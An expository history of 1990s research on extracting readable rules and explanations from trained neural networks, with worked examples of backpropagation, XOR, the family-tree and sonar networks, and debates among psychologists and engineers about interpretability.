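# Knowledge extraction from neural networks in the 1990s: motives, methods and the hope of better performance

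## How a neural network of the period stored what it had learned

Knowledge extraction from neural networks means turning what a trained network has learned into a form that people can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a diagram of clusters. It became a research subject after 1986, when a practical method for training networks with several layers came into wide use, and psychologists and computer scientists worked on it through the 1990s. A neural network is a program, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions for that task. It stores what it has learned as a collection of numbers. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994), an early survey of the subject, repeated the usual complaint that networks look like black boxes, with no explanation of how they get from a given input to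 a given output.

### Units, weights and biases

A network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites the next (if positive) or inhibits it (if negative). In *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, an article for general readers, Hinton (1992) divides a unit's work into two steps. First, the unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection and adds up the products to get its total input. Then it passes the total through a fixed function to get its activation, which goes on to other units.

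Most units also have a bias, a constant that enters the sum whatever the inputs are. A unit with a positive bias is on unless something turns it off, and a unit with a negative bias is off unless something turns it on. The usual function for the second step was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any total input x into an activation y between 0 and 1:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 5 gives 0.993 and a total of −5 gives 0.007.

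A unit with three inputs might have weights of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 and a bias of −0.5. If the first and third inputs are 1 and the second is 0, the total is 2.0 + 0 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the activation is 0.62. If the second input is also 1, the total rises to 2.0 and the activation to 0.88.

The most common arrangement has three layers. Input units hold the raw data, output units hold the answer, and the hidden units between them have no direct contact with the outside world. One of Hinton's examples reads handwritten digits with 256 input units (one for each small patch of the image), nine hidden units and ten output units. Every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next, which makes 2,394 weights. These weights and the biases hold everything the network has learned about digits. The network is tiny by later standards. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The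 Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of attempts to interpret networks, that networks of the period were often small enough for a person to interpret by hand.

### What hidden units are for

Without hidden units, a network tends to give similar outputs to similar inputs, and some tasks require the opposite. The standard case is exclusive-or (XOR): the answer should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 if both or neither are. The inputs 00 and 11 have nothing in common, yet they need the same answer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, trained a network on this problem hundreds of times. In one of their solutions a single hidden unit has a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −6.4 from each input. The output unit has a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. Working the sums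 through gives this:

| Inputs | Hidden total | Hidden activation | Output total | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.16 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −4.2 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.10 | 0.11 |

The targets in training were 0.1 and 0.9, because a sigmoid unit reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights. The table shows that the hidden unit comes on when neither input is on, and then keeps the output low. The direct connections handle the case where both inputs are on. Rumelhart and colleagues had also designed an XOR network by hand, roughly the mirror image of the trained one, in which the hidden unit detects that both inputs are on.

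### Backpropagation

The method that found those weights is backpropagation. Training starts from examples, each of which pairs an input with a desired output. The error on one example is half the sum, over the output units, of the squared difference between the actual activation y and the desired activation d:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Each weight should change slightly in the direction that lowers the error, E. Backpropagation finds that direction for all the weights with one forward pass, which computes the activations, and one backward pass. Nudging each weight and measuring the change in error would also work, but it would take a separate run of the network for every weight.

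If the three-input unit above is an output unit that should have given 1 instead of 0.62, the difference, y − d, is −0.38. The slope of the sigmoid is y(1 − y) = 0.235. Multiplying the two gives −0.089, the rate at which the error changes with the unit's total input. Multiplying this by the activation at the other end of a connection gives the rate for that connection's weight, which is −0.089 for the first and third inputs and 0 for the second, which was off. Each weight then changes by its rate times a learning rate set by the experimenter, in the direction that reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight goes from 2.0 to 2.044, the third from −1.0 to −0.956 and the bias from −0.5 to −0.456. The same input now produces 0.65. Training repeats such steps many times; the XOR network took 558 sweeps through its four patterns.

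A hidden unit has no desired activation, so the backward pass calculates a substitute from the units it feeds. It multiplies the rate already computed for each of those units by the weight of the connection to it, then adds the products. If a hidden unit strongly excites an output unit whose activation was too high, the procedure therefore tends to lower the hidden unit's activation strongly. In principle the procedure can settle in a poor solution that no small step improves, but this happened in only two of the XOR runs.

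According to Hinton, Paul Werbos invented back-propagation around 1974 as a doctoral student at Harvard, but it attracted little notice. David Rumelhart and David Parker each rediscovered it in the early 1980s. It became popular through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short article in *Nature* whose examples included a network that had learned two family trees. The article emphasized the hidden units. The task specifies what the output units should do but not what the hidden units should do, so the learning procedure is in effect "deciding what these units should represent".

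Which function each hidden unit ends up with depends partly on chance, because experimenters start with small random weights. If all the weights started out equal, the hidden units would receive the same corrections and remain identical.

A problem in the 1985 report shows how odd a learned code can be. The network had to reproduce eight patterns, each with a single 1 in eight positions, after passing them through three hidden units. A programmer would number the patterns in binary, from 000 to 111, and training often arrived at a code of that kind. In the run that Rumelhart and colleagues printed, however, the network solved the task using a half-on unit in four of the eight codes. The first pattern became 0.5, 0, 0 and the last became 0, 0, 0.5.

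### Local and distributed representation

The input layer of that network has one unit for each pattern. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. The three hidden units instead use a distributed representation, in which each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items.

Local schemes are easy to read because the person who builds the network can say what each unit stands for. Distributed schemes are attractive because they generalise without extra machinery. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans do not, the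 corrections weaken the connections from the units that all apes share, leaving the association with onions to the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes.

Facts are hard to look up in such a network. Each connection helps to hold many patterns. A pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere, and the weights only allow the network to re-create it. Hinton and colleagues conclude that one cannot point to the place where a particular item is stored.

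A group of units can represent a point precisely even if each unit responds to a wide range of inputs. In one analysis, each unit responds to anything within a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions. With n units, the accuracy with which the group locates a single point is proportional to n × r^(k−1), so in six dimensions doubling the radius makes the group 32 times more accurate. The advantage disappears when many points are close together, because the zones then overlap too much to tell the points apart. Where the advantage holds, a description of what activates a single unit captures little of what the group encodes.

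### A network with a memory

The networks described so far treat every input afresh. That is awkward for language, where the right response to a word depends on the words before it. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, adapted an earlier design by Michael Jordan, in which the network's previous output came back as part of its next input. Elman fed back the hidden activations instead. After each step the network copies them, one for one, onto a set of context units, and at the next step the context units feed the hidden layer alongside the new input. With x(t) for the input at step t, h(t) for the hidden activations, y(t) for the output and σ for the sigmoid, the simple recurrent network follows two equations:

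h(t) = σ( W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b )

y(t) = σ( V h(t) + c )

W, U and V are tables of weights, and b and c are biases. The context units start at 0.5. The copying connections keep a fixed weight of 1.0, and backpropagation adjusts the rest. Because h(t − 1) depends on h(t − 2), which depends on h(t − 3), and so on, the present state can retain traces of much earlier inputs.

Elman usually trained such networks to predict the next item in a sequence, so the sequence itself supplied the correct answers. One sequence had 3,000 bits, in which every third bit was the XOR of the two before it and the others were random. A network with one input unit, two hidden units, two context units and one output unit went through it 600 times. Its error then dropped at every third bit, the only place where prediction was possible, and stayed high elsewhere. Another sequence mixed the syllables "ba", "dii"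 and "guuu" in random order. The network could not predict which consonant was coming, but after a consonant it predicted the right vowel and the right number of repetitions. The hidden activations must therefore include some count of the repetitions, though no part of the design is set aside for it.

### Expert systems and their rules

Researchers tried to translate what a network had learned into forms such as if-then rules, which came from a different kind of program. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define an expert system as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific field to solving problems. This knowledge typically consists of rules, such as "IF the engine turns over AND the fuel gauge reads empty, THEN conclude that the car is out of fuel." A separate part of the program, the inference mechanism, checks which conditions hold, draws the conclusions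 and feeds them into further rules. As Baron explains, this mechanism stays the same from one field to the next, and only the rules change. Each rule is stored in one place, where a person can read, dispute or delete it.

The hard part of building a rule-based system was obtaining the rules. Knowledge engineers had to interview or test human experts, and then find a compact statement of what the experts understood. Baron mentions both technical and psychological obstacles. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter on a later way of obtaining such knowledge, adds that many tasks have no experts to interview. These difficulties are commonly called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A neural network needs only examples, so it avoids the interviews, but it stores what it learns in its weights.

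### Judging an extracted description

Rules extracted from a network can be good in several ways. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), which describes a method for turning a network into a decision tree, treats three of these as separate qualities. Fidelity is how often the extracted description gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is how often a description, or the network itself, is correct on cases outside the training set. Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the description.

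A rule can be completely faithful to a network and completely inaccurate, or the reverse. Suppose a species of mushroom is poisonous exactly when it smells foul, but a network has learned to go by spots instead. Rule A classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has spots and edible otherwise, so it matches the network. Rule B classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul and edible otherwise, so it is accurate.

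| Mushrooms | Spots | Foul smell | Truth | Network | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous |
| 3 | no | no | edible | edible | edible | edible |
| 2 | yes | no | edible | poisonous | poisonous | edible |
| 2 | no | yes | poisonous | edible | edible | poisonous |

The network is right on six mushrooms out of ten. Rule A matches the network every time, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy is 60%. Rule B is always right but agrees with the network on only six mushrooms, so its accuracy is 100% and its fidelity is 60%. Rule B is better for deciding which mushrooms to eat, but predicting what the network will do, or explaining why it fails, requires Rule A. The scores also depend on the test cases, since both rules would score 100% on both measures if tested on only the first six mushrooms.

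The network may have made its mistake through overfitting, which is fitting accidental details of the training cases at the cost of accuracy on new ones. If every spotted mushroom in the training set also smelled foul, spots would have been a reliable cue within that set. Backpropagation does not prevent this. It tunes the network's parameters to best fit a training set (Mitchell, 1997, *Artificial Neural Networks*), and an accidental pattern in the sample lowers the training error just as a real one does.

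Comprehensibility is harder to measure, so researchers often used size as a substitute, such as the number of rules or the number of conditions in each. Size matters because perfect fidelity is easy to achieve if the description can be any length. For a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a list of its outputs for every possible input would match the network exactly but would have 1,048,576 lines.

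## Who wanted to look inside trained networks, and why

Psychologists and engineers trained the same kinds of network but wanted different things from analyzing them. Psychologists used a network as a model of some part of the mind, and it was of little use to them if nobody could explain how it worked. Engineers often had a network that already did its job, and wanted reasons for its answers or rules they could use elsewhere.

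### Psychology: does a working network explain anything?

Psychologists called their networks connectionist models. In 1988 Smolensky, a connectionist theorist, wrote that connectionism had grown in about five years from "an obscure cult" into a vigorous presence at meetings of the Cognitive Science Society. Green (2001) explained part of the attraction in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*. Older models of the mind were programs that manipulated symbols by rules. They tended to crash when information was missing, and their programmers had to supply most of the concepts in advance. Networks learned from examples and still made reasonable guesses after damage. In *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, McClelland (1988) credited them with explaining basic findings in new ways and giving unified accounts of results that had seemed contradictory.

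McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of a theory, although it may help researchers develop one. In an older kind of simulation, the programmer wrote each step of the theory into the program. A trained network gets its weights from backpropagation, so a modeller can build one that works without knowing how it works. Its success may also come from the learning algorithm, the number of units or the shape of the activation function, which the modeller's hypothesis usually does not mention. McCloskey therefore required that a network be transparent under analysis, meaning that researchers can find out which factors produce its performance. On this view, knowledge extraction is part of the psychologist's job, because the simulation supports no theory without it.

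Green illustrated the worry with an imaginary historian who codes the political and economic conditions before many past uprisings and trains a network to output what followed. Given the conditions in France before the revolution, the network correctly outputs the overthrow of the government. The historian has still learned nothing about why revolutions happen, because the hidden units do not correspond to anything in history or politics. Green had trained a network with the same drawback. After learning 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as turning "if p then q" into "not p or q", it got the other 20% right with no further training. According to Green, nobody could describe the activity of its hidden layer in logical terms.

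In 1993, Mark Seidenberg, who had built a well-known model of reading aloud with McClelland, defended connectionist theories in *Psychological Science*, the journal that had published McCloskey's article. According to Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), Seidenberg distinguished two kinds of theory. A descriptive theory organises the data on one phenomenon and predicts more data of the same kind. An explanatory theory derives the phenomenon from a small set of concepts that researchers have independent reasons to accept. Seidenberg claimed that connectionist theories were explanatory, with general principles of network learning as the concepts and the facts of a particular domain, such as English spelling, as the conditions under which they operate.

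The reading model gives examples of the claims such a theory would contain. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that a single process handles regular words, exceptions such as "pint" and invented words, and that the mind holds no explicit list of words. The traditional account had two processes, one for words that follow the spelling rules and another for exceptions. Seidenberg and McClelland also made more specific claims, including a new link between how common a word is and how consistently its spelling maps to sound. Some of these claims preceded the simulation and some came out of it. Psychologists can test all of them on people, and none refers to a particular unit or weight.

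In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green (1998) counted every unit and connection in a network as a theoretical term and objected that a network has hundreds of them, many of them optional. Goldsmith replied that scientists, not models, put forward theories. The modeller treats the network much like a subject in an experiment, works out which of its properties matter, and states the theory in an article.

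The best example in the exchange is work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog", and also errors based on how words look. An earlier network had made the same mix of errors when damaged. In 1993 Plaut and Shallice varied the definition of the task, the arrangement of units, the training procedure and the way of scoring the network, and found that these choices hardly affected the pattern of errors. In all the versions, each word's meaning had become an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that the network settles into from any similar pattern, and the errors seemed to depend on this shared property. This comes close to the analysis that McCloskey had asked for, since it separates the factors that produce the result from those that happen to be present.

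Green's 2001 article disputes McCloskey's comparison of networks to laboratory animals. McCloskey had suggested that psychologists could use networks, like animals, for experiments that would be impossible on people, with the added advantage of knowing the network's exact structure. Green objects that results from rats carry over to humans because the two species share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, and that nobody has shown a comparable likeness between people and networks. Green adds that running a network is only a mathematical derivation, whose result could not have been different.

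The second objection proves little, because people often do not know what follows from a set of equations until they work it out. The first is serious. Plaut and Shallice showed which property of their networks produced the errors, but this does not establish that the human brain has the same property. Psychologists can use extraction to work out what explanation of reading a network implies, but they need evidence from readers to find out whether it is true.

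Watson, a philosopher who commented on a symposium about connectionist models and psychology, recalled in *Definitions and Interpretations* that arguments over words repeatedly halted the discussion. By the end of the day, anyone who said "rule", "psychological theory" or even "model" had to apologise for it.

### Rules without interviews

Builders of expert systems had the more practical aim of getting past the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. If they could turn a trained network into rules, the rules could go straight into an expert system. Stephen Gallant tried this with medical diagnosis in 1988. Baron notes that Gallant offered the method as a tool for knowledge engineers, not a replacement for them, because it could produce a great many rules, some of them irrelevant.

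Jude Shavlik, Geoffrey Towell and Mark Craven, at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, observed that people often know something about a task, but not enough to perform it well. So they built the known rules into a network, trained it on examples to correct and complete them, and then extracted the improved rules. Experts get the knowledge back in the form they supplied it, so they can check what the training changed and reuse the result.

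Craven and Shavlik also worked on ordinary networks that had started with no rules, and called these networks' incomprehensible representations a "significant limitation". In an article on data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data, Shavlik and a colleague wrote that people seldom used networks for this purpose because the resulting models were hard to understand and took too long to train. Extraction could remove only the first obstacle. That obstacle mattered more in data mining than elsewhere, because a person who wants to learn something from a database gains little from a model that predicts well but cannot be understood. The same was true of scientists with large bodies of measurements.

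Machine-learning researchers already had a readable alternative in decision trees, which classify a case through a chain of questions. *Symbolic Representation of Neural Networks*, published in the magazine *Computer* in 1996, explains that they did not simply use trees because networks often classified new cases better, although the networks' predictions came without explanations. Rule extraction promised to combine the accuracy of networks with the readability of trees.

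In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer, at the University of Colorado in Boulder, considered symbolic descriptions crucial for interpreting a network and explaining its behaviour. They added that in some domains such a description might generalise more robustly than the network it came from.

### Grammars and spoken language

C. Lee Giles and Christian Omlin, at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, studied networks that learned formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. Giles and Omlin worked on grammatical inference, the problem of recovering these rules from a finite number of strings in the language and, usually, some outside it. A network learns to sort the strings, and the researcher then tries to extract a finite automaton, a machine with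 a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it.

Such languages are artificial, but they are useful for research on extraction because the experimenter chose the grammar and can check whether an extracted automaton is correct. Medical and financial data offer no known correct rules to compare against, so a researcher can only ask experts whether the extracted rules seem reasonable.

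Stefan Wermter, who worked in Hamburg and later at the University of Sunderland, and his colleagues built a system that analysed spontaneous speech with many of Elman's simple recurrent networks, each responsible for part of the analysis. On new data from conversations about scheduling appointments, the networks' accuracy ranged from 79%, for deciding what kind of contribution a speaker was making, to 98%, for detecting that a speaker had restarted a phrase. However, the researchers could not yet interpret what the networks had learned. In *Knowledge Extraction from Transducer Neural Networks*, Wermter (2000) wrote that he wanted to do so to make networks more credible as a technique, improve their performance, and combine them more easily with symbolic programs.

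The third reason was the main one for people who built hybrid systems, which join networks to rule-based programs. Wermter and Sun (2000), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, explained why the combination appealed to engineers. Symbolic knowledge is easy to interpret and control, and a programmer can write it down quickly. Networks learn, generalise and tolerate faults. A system with both might have all these advantages, but knowledge must pass between its parts. Extraction carries knowledge from the network to the rules, and inserting rules into a network, as was done at Wisconsin, carries it the other way. McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre argued more bluntly, in an article with the same main title, that a network on its own always needs a person or a rule-based system to interpret it.

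Wermter and Sun thought that cognitive scientists would prefer a model made entirely of neural parts, since the brain is made of neurons. But people also reason with symbols, so even a purely neural model would need a symbolic interpretation at some level.

### Industrial processes and fuzzy rules

Process engineers wanted to know which measurements in a plant mattered most, and they did not need rules for that. Baron describes a study by Zhichao Guo and Robert Uhrig of a nuclear power plant's heat rate, which is the heat the plant uses per unit of electricity. The heat rate kept changing, which wasted energy, and the engineers wanted to know which of the plant's variables were responsible.

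They used sensitivity analysis. After training a network to predict the heat rate, they calculated how much its output y changes when one input x changes slightly and the others stay the same, which is the derivative ∂y/∂x. For a single sigmoid unit this is the weight w on the input times the slope of the sigmoid:

∂y/∂x = w · y(1 − y)

If the weight is 2.0 and the activation is 0.62, the derivative is 0.47. If other inputs raise the activation to 0.88, where the curve is flatter, the derivative for the same input drops to 0.21. The importance of an input therefore depends on the values of the others, and Guo and Uhrig averaged the derivatives over all the input patterns before ranking the variables. They had first grouped the plant's records into clusters with a second kind of network, and trained the predicting network on the cluster centres.

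The result is a short list that an engineer can act on, but it calls for caution. An average that keeps the signs would give a low rank to a variable that raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the rest, as each input does in the XOR problem. Sherif Hashem tested derivatives on a simple sine-like function and found that the network approximated them less precisely than the function itself. Baron also points out that Guo and Uhrig did not compare their ranking with one from a classical statistical method. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a network was needed to find the plant's important variables.

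Fuzzy rules were another response to numerical data. In an ordinary rule, the condition "the temperature is high" is either true or false, so a reading just below the threshold counts the same as a very low one. In a fuzzy rule, the condition can be true to a degree, such as 0.7. Baron saw research moving towards fuzzy rules in 1994, because translating a network into ordinary rules lost its ability to handle numbers, and because classical expert systems dealt badly with uncertain or incomplete information.

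### Users, lenders and safety

An engineer who understood a network might still have to justify it to other people. Bullinaria, at Birkbeck College in London, gives the example of a bank in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*. In some countries a lender may not refuse credit without giving a reason, and "because our neural network said so" would not generally count as one. A rule extracted from the network might count, but only if it is faithful to the network, meaning that it states the actual basis for the network's decision.

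Bullinaria's other practical example is safety. If a failure could injure people, those responsible have to decide whether to trust a system they do not fully understand. High accuracy on a test set is some evidence, but the dangerous situations may be rare and missing from the test. A readable description lets an engineer look for conditions under which the network would do something wrong, without waiting for them to occur. In 2004 researchers examined rules extracted from a neural network in an adaptive flight control system, to see whether they could help verify the network as engineers verify other software.

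Bullinaria, who worked in a psychology department, also wanted to predict the effects of damage to a network. Psychologists can remove units or connections from a model of reading to study disorders like those that follow brain injury. Engineers can use the same experiment to learn how well a system would survive a fault.

A group at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane was most concerned with ordinary users. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), the survey that later authors in the field cited most often, warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some means of explanation. The group repeated the point for years. *The truth is in there* (1997) calls the lack of explanation a "recognized impediment" to wider use. It separates explaining a particular decision, which a rejected borrower needs,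 from explaining everything the network has learned, which a safety inspector or scientist needs. The second is much harder because the description has to cover cases that have not yet come up.

The standard behind these complaints came from expert systems. A user who doubted an expert system's conclusion could ask for the rules that had led to it, and researchers had studied how to present such explanations since the 1970s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* cites a 1977 article on production rules in a consultation program and several later ones on explanation as a dialogue with the user. It also cites work on automating knowledge acquisition for expert systems, which had been Gallant's motive.

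### Who met and cited whom

The engineers knew one another's work well. The Queensland survey cites Gallant, the Wisconsin work on refined rules, Giles and colleagues on automata, and several papers on fuzzy systems. Wermter cites Shavlik, Giles and Omlin, Andrews and Diederich, and Elman. For *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues trained an Elman network on sentences from a primary-school reader of about 1950 and extracted automata from it. They presented this as a departure from the work of Giles and Omlin, whose networks had learned grammars the experimenters had defined in advance. The team included a linguist from New Zealand and a student of information systems from Germany, and the paper appeared at a conference on language learning.

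Psychologists had a largely separate literature. Goldsmith lists about a dozen works on techniques for probing a network, including studies by Hinton, Elman, and Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg. None is by Shavlik, Giles or the Queensland group, although by 1998 they had been publishing on extraction for years. Both literatures cite the early studies by Hinton and Elman.

Some researchers belonged to both communities. Smolensky, whose theoretical work the psychologists debated, also wrote a report with Clayton McMillan and Michael Mozer on extracting and refining rules. Colorado's computer science department and its Institute of Cognitive Science issued the report jointly. The journal *Connection Science* published both Giles and Omlin's work on rules and a psychologists' method for interpreting hidden units.

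The Neural Information Processing Systems conference, NIPS, accepted extraction papers from both Wisconsin and Colorado. The Neuro-Nîmes meetings in France included early work on interpreting a network that bid at bridge and on producing fuzzy rules. AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence, hosted a workshop devoted to rule extraction in 1996. On 4 and 5 December 1998, Wermter and Ron Sun held a workshop on hybrid neural systems in Denver, with 27 papers. The book that followed has chapters by the Queensland group, by Omlin and Giles, by Gallant, and by Elman with two colleagues. In another chapter, Marilyn Vaughn and colleagues extract explanations from a network that classifies patients with low back pain.

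## Reading weights and hidden units by hand, 1986 to 1992

The earliest way to find out what a network had learned was to look at its weights. Rumelhart and colleagues did this in their 1986 *Nature* article, with a network that had learned two family trees. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gave the Cognitive Science Society a longer account of the same experiment.

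### The family-tree network

One family is English and the other Italian. Each has 12 people in three generations. The two trees have the same shape, so each person has a counterpart in the other family, as Colin has in Alfonso. The trees yield 104 triples of the form (person, relationship, person), such as (Colin, mother, Victoria). The network receives the first two terms and has to supply the third.

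The network has 24 input units for the people and 12 for the relationships, one unit each. The person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups of hidden units feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. The network has 576 weights in total. When asked for Colin's aunts, it should turn on two output units, because he has two aunts.

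Hinton gave each person a separate input unit to make the problem difficult. The input therefore doesn't encode that Colin is young or English, and any such feature in the hidden units must come from the triples.

Hinton trained the network on 100 triples for 1,500 sweeps, until it answered all of them correctly, and tested it on the other four. One run got all four right, and a second run, from different random weights, got three. The test had only eight answers across the two runs, but it was hard. In training, the first person in each held-out triple had never appeared with the correct answer and had appeared with other people, so a method that relied on direct correlations between the two would have done very badly. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later presented a method that generalised better on family relationships than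 any published before it.

### How to read a Hinton diagram

Rumelhart and colleagues printed the weights into the six person units as what is now called a Hinton diagram. Each hidden unit has its own panel with two rows of 12 squares, one square for each incoming weight. The English people are in the top row, with each Italian counterpart directly underneath. White squares show excitatory weights and black squares show inhibitory ones, and the area of each square is proportional to the size of the weight.

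In the panel for unit 1, counterparts have squares of opposite colours, so the unit separates the English from the Italians. Most of the other units do not distinguish nationality, so their two rows look much alike. An English person and the Italian counterpart therefore have similar codes, and what the network learns about one family carries over to the other. Hinton found a sign of this sharing in the test answers, where the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the wrong family each time.

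Unit 2 responds to generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation. Unit 6 responds to the branch of the family. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain how such features produce answers. If the input person belongs to generation 3 and the relationship requires someone one generation up, the answer must belong to generation 2. Hinton calls such a step a micro-inference. One micro-inference is rarely enough to determine the answer. For Colin's aunts, knowing the generation, nationality and sex narrows the candidates to Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer, and something else has to exclude Victoria, his mother.

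None of the six person units responds to the person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. The likely reason is that each of the 12 relationship terms already fixes the sex of the answer. An aunt, for example, is always a woman. One of the six relationship units only predicts the sex of the answer. If the list had included "spouse", the sex of the first person would have mattered, and Hinton expected that there would have been more pressure on the person units to represent it.

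Hinton also suggested describing a unit by listing the people who turn it on, rather than by giving it a meaning. This avoids arguing over whether the network understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and a good division makes the family's regularities easy to express. Units with intermediate activations, such as unit 2, fit this scheme only roughly.

The weights were readable partly because the researchers shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, a technique called weight decay. A weight that did nothing to reduce the error shrank towards zero, so the size of each remaining square indicated how useful that weight was. Without decay, the network needed only 573 sweeps to bring the error close to zero. Decay could also mislead a reader, because it sometimes led two units to develop nearly the same weights and share a job that one could have done. It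 favours a small sum of squared weights, and two units with weights of 0.5w have a smaller sum (0.5w²) than one unit with a weight of w (w²).

### A network that can be read completely

The *Nature* article also contains a much smaller network, for detecting symmetry. It has six input units, two hidden units and one output unit, which should come on only if a pattern of six 0s and 1s reads the same from both ends. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the weights into one hidden unit were:

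14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

In a symmetrical pattern the weights cancel in pairs, so their sum is 0. The hidden unit stays off because its bias is negative, and the output unit comes on because its own bias is positive. The asymmetrical pattern 100010 gives 14.2 + 3.6 = 17.8, which turns the hidden unit on, and the hidden unit then turns the output off. The other hidden unit has practically the same weights with the signs reversed, so it turns on for patterns whose sum at the first unit is negative.

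The solution works for every pattern because the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The eight possible left halves produce eight different sums, so only the mirror-image right half can cancel each of them. A person can check this by hand and be certain that the network is correct.

Mueller and colleagues call the 1986 article arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the present-day attempt to reverse-engineer networks. They credit it with labelling the rule behind each neuron and weight. That is a fair description of its work on the symmetry network, but its account of the family-tree network is less complete. It identifies the features that units 1, 2 and 6 represent and describes little of what units 3, 4 and 5 do.

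### Sonar echoes from rocks and metal cylinders

R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski applied the same kind of reading to real measurements in 1988. Their network classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder or a rock of roughly the same shape. ibiblio's *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes to the public copy of the data, describes 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, recorded at many angles. The transmitted signal was a chirp that rose in frequency. Each echo became 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each representing the energy in one frequency band.

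The network had 60 input units, two output units and at most 24 hidden units. In one series of experiments Gorman and Sejnowski divided the echoes at random. Some divisions gave poor results, presumably because certain angles were scarce in the training set. They then balanced the angles as well as they could between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each, with these average results over ten runs:

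| Hidden units | Weights, without biases | Correct in training | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 186 | 98.1% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 372 | 99.4% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 744 | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 1,488 | 100.0% | 89.2% |

A simple program that gave each echo the label of the most similar known echo was right 82.7% of the time. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%, although they may have used information in the raw sound that is missing from the 60 numbers.

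Gorman and Sejnowski interpreted the network with three hidden units. Baron writes that they chose it for its performance, but the network with 12 hidden units did better by almost three percentage points. The smaller network's advantage was that it had a quarter as many weights.

To see what a hidden unit responded to, they multiplied each of the 60 input values by its weight and looked at the products before the unit added them up. The weights for the lowest and highest frequencies were negative, so an echo with energy across the whole range turned the hidden units off. In between, bands of positive and negative weights alternated. Suppose that three neighbouring frequencies have weights of −2, 4 and −2 (invented numbers, for illustration):

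| Energy in the three bands | Sum | Effect on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (flat) | −1.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 0 | none |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 (gradual rise) | −0.6 + 2.0 − 1.4 = 0 | none |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 (narrow peak) | −0.2 + 3.6 − 0.2 = 3.2 | strong excitation |

Echoes from the cylinder generally covered a wide band and hardly activated the three hidden units, while echoes from rocks tended to have a narrow peak. If no hidden unit responded, the biases made the network answer "cylinder", but even a weak response from one was enough for "rock". The units were tuned to peaks at different central frequencies.

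Some rock echoes were wide, and the network classified even these correctly. Its weights matched the exact positions of peaks and gaps in the echoes, which Gorman and Sejnowski thought was more like matching against a model than detecting simple features. "Narrow means rock" is the easiest summary to remember, but it only approximates what the network had learned, and it fails on the unusual echoes for which an explanation would be most useful.

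### Bidding rules from a bridge network

In 1990, L. Bochereau and P. Bourgine went from interpreting hidden units to writing rules. Their network took a bridge hand as input and produced the opening bid, which could be in a suit, in no trumps or a pass. According to Baron, four hidden units each had their strongest weights from the cards of one suit. Another unit followed the number of points in the hand. Bridge players count points to judge a hand's strength, usually 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack.

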